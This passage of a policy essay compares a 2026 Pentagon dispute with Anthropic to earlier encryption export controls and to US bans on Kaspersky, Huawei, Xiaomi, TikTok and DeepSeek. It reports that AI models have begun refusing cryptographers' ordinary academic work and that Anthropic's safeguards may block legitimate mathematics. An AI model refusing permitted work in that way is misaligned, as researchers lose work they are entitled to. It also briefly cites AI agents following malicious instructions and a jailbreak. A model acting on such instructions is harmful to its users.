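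Market pressure was probably the main reason the old policy became unworkable. Online commerce needed encryption, and foreign companies were ready to supply it. Open-source programmers also worked together across borders, so if an American program was exported without encryption, someone abroad could add it. The Pentagon had reason to relent too, because it wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build in strong security if they could not export the result. Trade associations used similar reasoning against the designation of Anthropic in 2026.

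Politics better explains why the administration loosened the controls when it did. In 1999 a bill to loosen them had passed all five House committees responsible for it and was headed for a vote. By changing the regulations itself, the administration kept powers that a new law might have removed. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Meanwhile, Europeans had learned about Echelon, an American-led interception network, and become less willing to follow US encryption policy. In June 2000 the European Union ended encryption export controls among its members and close partners, and the United States followed a month later.

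The courts seem to have mattered less, and mostly because they might rule against the government. No final judgment forced it to change the rules, and Gore announced the change two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion. But Bernstein's victory in May had raised the possibility that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code. The new rules included special provisions for source code and gave the government a way to end the case.

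The economic gain is harder to measure. The cr.yp.to blog (2024), on Bernstein's own website, disputes a talk that linked the growth of companies such as Amazon to the 1999 change, on the grounds that customers had plenty of other reasons to like a convenient shop. The same caution applies to forecasts of what export controls on AI would cost.

### How well the precedent fits AI

EFF thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as restrictions on encryption did. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, published by Foreign Policy in Focus, likens the June order to the PGP investigation and argues that the order achieved little because customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model had completed a 32-step simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. It was an imperfect substitute for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, which had succeeded more often,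 but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

The comparison is weaker on enforcement. After PGP reached the internet, no order to Zimmermann could bring back the copies. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so Anthropic could cut off everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A developer that publishes its weights is in much the same position as Zimmermann, because anyone with enough computing power can run their own copy. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore good evidence that controls on published models would leak, but it is a poor guide to whether the government can switch off a hosted one.

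The speech argument also fits published models better than paid access to a model. Researchers can study and discuss weights that a developer releases, although weights are much harder to read than source code. Judge Nelson wrote that most people only want to use encryption, and buying access to Fable is closer to that kind of use. The Pentagon dispute involves a separate question, whether a model's design is itself speech.

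Supporters of AI controls can also argue that AI poses a different kind of danger from encryption. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can use it to hide, but not to break into someone's computer, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help its user attack others. EFF partly accepts this, writing that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations". The difference is only partial, since defenders use the same models to repair their own systems. Still, the balance of benefits and harms may be different for AI, so the National Research Council's verdict on encryption does not automatically apply to it.

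Encryption exporters in the 1990s had an advantage over Anthropic in one respect. Their software had its own entry on a published control list, so they could find out in advance that they needed a licence, whereas Anthropic learned this from a letter. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created such an entry for model weights.

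### The old dispute returns

In December 2026 the NSA and cryptographers were again arguing about research, this time because of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked them to pause that work, but did not know whether all of them had. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. VandeHei compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", but thought the approach was smart. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency denies slowing AI down.

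The cryptographer Paul Grubbs, in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), fears that a request to pause, though not a government ban, could do more damage than the old controls. He calls the safety concerns legitimate, but says that models have begun to refuse colleagues' ordinary academic work and that the NSA could now get the control over independent research that it has sought for half a century. He cites reports that the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted research and privileged access to discoveries. Anthropic has also forbidden customers to use Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". It expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admits that they may block some legitimate mathematics.

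Castro (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. He argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave businesses and the government more exposed, and that secure encryption depends on open research and responsible disclosure.

The NSA has a better case for delay than it had in 1980, because the "blockbuster" it feared seems to have arrived. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Withholding research methods that could help attackers is reasonable while people replace the vulnerable systems, and both companies are already withholding them. Stopping researchers from testing the replacements is much harder to justify. In 1980 an author who disagreed with the NSA could publish anyway, but a cryptographer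 who needs a frontier model today depends on a few companies, all of which have reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

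## Bans on foreign firms: Kaspersky, Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek

Anthropic was the first American company the Pentagon labelled a supply-chain risk, according to Quartz. The US government's earlier security bans on technology suppliers mostly targeted Russian and Chinese firms. Those cases help show whether Anthropic's defenders object to such bans in general or only when the target is American. The civil-liberties groups look fairly consistent, because several of them also opposed the law against TikTok. The technology industry looks less consistent, although foreign firms can pose a risk that Anthropic does not, because a hostile government may be able to force them to help it.

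### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab is an antivirus company based in Moscow. In September 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security ordered most federal agencies to begin removing its products within 90 days. The company had about two months to respond before the decision became final. In December Congress wrote a broader ban into law, covering the whole federal government.

Judge David Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, recorded the three reasons a homeland-security official gave Congress:

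- Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence.
- Russian law lets the intelligence services demand a company's help and intercept messages on Russian networks.
- Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects.

An expert added that Russia could exploit this access without the company's cooperation. At a Senate hearing, Marco Rubio asked six intelligence agency heads whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. But nobody showed publicly that the company had helped anyone break in. Kaspersky Lab pointed out in its complaint that homeland-security officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence of such help.

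Kaspersky argued that the law was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected that argument in November 2018. The government had stopped only its own use of the software and everyone else could still buy it, so Judge Tatel did not think the burden on Kaspersky was so far out of proportion to the security purpose that Congress must have meant to punish the company. He called the ban "prophylactic, not punitive", and wrote that Congress need not wait for a threat to cause provable harm.

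That reasoning supports the Pentagon's claim that it can exclude Anthropic without proof of planned sabotage. Tatel also explained that debarment would have been inadequate because agencies would have kept the software they already owned, and contractors could have kept using some off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon faced a similar problem with Claude.

Tatel described the Kaspersky ban as "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", according to Courthouse News. Hegseth went far beyond that by ordering military suppliers to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

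### Huawei

The United States imposed two bans on Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In August 2018, Congress passed a defence act that barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment, starting in 2019, and from contracting with companies that used it, starting in 2020. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to sell it chips or software. The listing limited what Huawei could buy, unlike the June 2026 order on Claude, which limited what Anthropic could provide to others.

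Officials feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on or disrupt communications. The export listing also relied on criminal charges that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran. Washington published little direct evidence of deliberate backdoors. A British centre that inspected Huawei's code reported serious security flaws in 2019, but British officials blamed poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. Huawei sued over the contract ban, and a federal judge in Texas ruled against the company in February 2020, finding that the ban did not amount to punishment by Congress.

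The export ban met resistance from industry and researchers. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2020 that broad limits on chip sales to Huawei would seriously disrupt American chipmakers. Its objection concerned lost sales, not whether the government had treated Huawei fairly. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision after Chinese academics protested and the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

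### Xiaomi

On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company". An order Trump had issued in November would have required Americans to sell their Xiaomi shares. The Pentagon explained its reasons only after Xiaomi sued.

The Pentagon's case against Xiaomi took up two pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). It relied on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and on a Chinese state award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for building socialism. More than 500 entrepreneurs had won the same award, including makers of infant formula and chili sauce. The Pentagon had also misquoted the statute.

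The judge suspended Xiaomi's listing on 12 March. He accepted that courts owe the government extra deference on national security, but found that the Pentagon had not connected its facts to its conclusion. He also rejected the Pentagon's reading of "affiliated", which could have covered a company that merely shared a "common purpose" with the Chinese military. He held that the word required common ownership or effective control. The Pentagon agreed in May to take Xiaomi off the list, JD Supra reported.

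The case of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, closely resembles Anthropic's, although the statutes and courts were different. In both, the Pentagon defended a short memorandum and a broad dictionary meaning of one word. The judge in Xiaomi's case chose the narrower meaning, but in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit majority in Anthropic's case accepted a broad reading of "manipulate".

Xiaomi also had clearer evidence of harm from a security label. Its shares fell by 9.5% in about a month, reducing its market value by roughly $10 billion, while its competitors' shares rose. A large European customer withdrew from a planned partnership, and two others said they would have to focus on other brands.

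The Cato Institute, which later joined the free-speech coalition supporting Anthropic, presented the Xiaomi ruling as a judicial check on the abuse of national-security claims. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Court Blocks Trump-Era Designation of Xiaomi as a Chinese Military Company* (2021), the ruling followed other injunctions against the first Trump administration's attempts to block Chinese technology firms.

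### TikTok

In August 2020 Trump used emergency economic powers to prohibit dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. Federal courts blocked the measures before they took effect, because Trump had exceeded the powers Congress had given the president. ByteDance then spent two years negotiating safeguards with the government, which decided the company's offer was inadequate.

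In 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal devices. In April 2024 it passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operation by 19 January 2025 or have the app banned in the United States. The House approved this law by 352 to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18.

The government wanted the law because it feared that China would collect data on 170 million American users and secretly change which videos they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline, relying only on the concern about data collection. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, then asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and whether it burdened much more speech than necessary.

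Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data, and the justices deferred to Congress's prediction that Beijing might use that power, even if it had not yet done so. They also noted that ByteDance could avoid the ban only by giving up control of TikTok, not by changing what the app showed its users, so they viewed the ban as a rule about ownership rather than content.

The justices kept the ruling narrow, writing that a law aimed at "any other speaker" would need a separate inquiry. They also relied only on the public record, not on classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with excluding that evidence and wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

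Gorsuch was more sceptical of the government's second reason. He wrote, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" Anthropic's supporters and the Pentagon later disagreed in much the same way about the values that Anthropic trains into Claude. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the law clearly affected protected speech. She cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, which FIRE and its allies later used to argue that Claude's design is expression.

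In *The U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Legitimate Free-Speech Concerns*, Free Press criticised the justices for never deciding whether the First Amendment applied. The group had opposed the law in court, as had EFF and the ACLU. Fitzhenry (2025), writing for a conservative news site, welcomed the ruling in *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*.

The government then declined to enforce the law it had just defended. After returning to office, Trump delayed enforcement for 75 days (The Race to the Bottom, *TikTok’s Journey to the West*), then repeatedly extended the delay. The Department of Justice wrote to Apple that the company had broken no law by continuing to serve TikTok, and gave up any claims against it. In *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) called the legal theory behind such letters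 radical because it let the president set aside Congress's powers over foreign affairs. Rozenshtein, who later filed as an amicus in support of Anthropic, thus objected both to the executive ignoring a statute to help a Chinese-owned company and to its using one against an American company.

In January 2026 ByteDance handed TikTok's American operation to a joint venture led by Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, and kept a 19.9% stake. In July the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, considered whether the device ban still applied. It concluded that the current American version of TikTok poses "no such risk", MeriTalk reported. On 10 August, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that they could use TikTok on government devices again.

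Critics took the reversal as proof that the danger had never been real. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) called the original ban a "moral panic" and said Trump had effectively given control to his friends. *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, attributed the restrictions largely to ownership and geopolitics.

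Ownership was the stated problem, so a real change of owner is a good reason to lift a ban. The dispute is over how much changed. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House lifts TikTok ban on government devices after ownership shift*, the Justice Department said TikTok had revised its recommendation algorithm. But investors in TikTok's competitors allege in the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that the deal preserved a deep "operational relationship" with ByteDance, which the law forbids.

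Some privacy advocates still consider the app dangerous. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in allowing it back on official phones, in remarks reproduced in EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026).

The better reason to doubt the government's sincerity is that the administration kept TikTok running in the year before the sale, while ByteDance still owned it. That is hard to reconcile with an urgent risk, though it does not show that Congress invented the risk.

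### DeepSeek

Governments responded much faster to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. They used several kinds of ban and gave different reasons for them.

The first actions against DeepSeek concerned data protection. On 30 January 2025 Italy's regulator, which had taken action against ChatGPT two years earlier, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator had new downloads suspended in February and found that the app had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek made changes.

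Taiwan and Australia emphasized security when they barred DeepSeek's chatbot from official use. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January. New York followed in February, citing surveillance and censorship by the Chinese government.

Members of the House also introduced a bill in February 2025 to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove the company's AI from its systems, even though the government had never labelled DeepSeek a supply-chain risk.

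Some of the evidence about DeepSeek comes from tests published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The center reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, and that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to promote American AI, so rivalry was involved as well as security. Still, the center published measurements that other researchers could try to repeat, while the government has published none for the jailbreak behind the June 2026 export order.

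These reasons justify different measures. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, a company can use one without sending any data to China. That removes the main privacy concern, but any censorship or weak safeguards trained into the model remain. Protecting data is therefore a good reason to ban the app, but justifying a ban on the weights requires evidence about how the model behaves.

### Consistency and self-interest

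Civil-liberties groups have been fairly consistent. EFF and the ACLU defended Americans' access to TikTok despite its Chinese owner, and EFF later made a similar argument about access to Claude Fable 5. They had less reason to fight bans on official devices, since those bans leave the public free to use the app.

OpenAI's position depended more on nationality. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it described DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and proposed bans on Chinese models in allied countries. A year later, ITI, a trade association that OpenAI belongs to, protested against the designation of Anthropic. Anthropic also treats ownership as a risk, and announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries such as China.

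This difference partly reflects a real difference in risk. Beijing can legally order a Chinese company to hand over data, and the company may be unable to refuse or to tell its customers. Even an honest supplier's promises cannot remove that danger. The Pentagon instead worried that Anthropic might act on its own convictions, which the company had stated openly.

But foreign control cannot explain every reaction, because the case against Xiaomi was weak on that point. The trade associations' later complaints about thin reasons and sudden penalties would also have applied to Xiaomi, yet its lawsuit attracted no comparable campaign. One reason is that Xiaomi won its injunction six weeks after suing, which left little time for a campaign to form. Sympathy for an American company probably also played a part in the later reaction. Anthropic appealed to that sympathy in its March request to suspend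 the designation, where it called itself "an American company committed to U.S. national security", as CCIA quotes.

Self-interest probably explains more of the industry's behaviour than sympathy does. A ban based on Chinese ownership cannot apply to a typical American software firm and may remove a competitor, whereas almost any such firm could face a ban based on contract terms.

The administration has also been inconsistent. National-security advocates defended the Pentagon's contract clause by saying that elected lawmakers, not companies, should set the limits. But when lawmakers voted by large majorities to restrict TikTok, the president declined to enforce the law.

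### What the courts relied on

The table compares the main court rulings on these bans with the two on Anthropic.

| Measure | Evidence of foreign control | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky ban, 2017 | Russian company under Russian law | Statute naming the company | Upheld |
| Huawei contract ban, 2018 | Chinese company under Chinese law | Statute naming the company | Upheld |
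| TikTok orders, 2020 | Chinese owner | General emergency powers | Blocked |
| Xiaomi listing, 2021 | No control by the Chinese state shown | General statute | Blocked |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Chinese owner | Statute naming the company | Upheld |
| Anthropic, section 3252 | None | General statute | Unlawful |
| Anthropic, section 4713 | None | General statute | Upheld, 2–1 |

The government won all three cases in which Congress had named the company, but only one of the four in which the executive chose the target. Seven rulings are a small sample, and the companies made different legal claims. TikTok is the closest comparison, because the owner and the main fears stayed the same between 2020 and 2024. In 2020 the challengers argued that the president lacked authority, which they could no longer do once Congress had passed a law.

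Foreign control helped the government in two ways. The Supreme Court wrote that a law aimed at a foreign adversary's control of a platform differs in kind from most regulation that affects speech. Foreign control also explained why Congress singled out one company. Tatel found that Kaspersky had identified no other product as vulnerable to exploitation as its own, and the justices pointed to TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese demands. The government has no such explanation for singling out Anthropic, because it conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model.

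A public record also mattered in court, although it did not have to prove that anyone had already done harm. Congress had held hearings on Kaspersky, and officials had negotiated with TikTok for years before the 2024 law. The Pentagon lost to Xiaomi with a record of only two pages.

The September ruling against Anthropic departs from this pattern because the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of an American company without a statute naming it or any evidence of foreign control. The court could do so partly because section 4713, unlike the Xiaomi statute, does not require a tie to a foreign state. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude an American supplier without showing the foreign tie that it failed to prove against Xiaomi.
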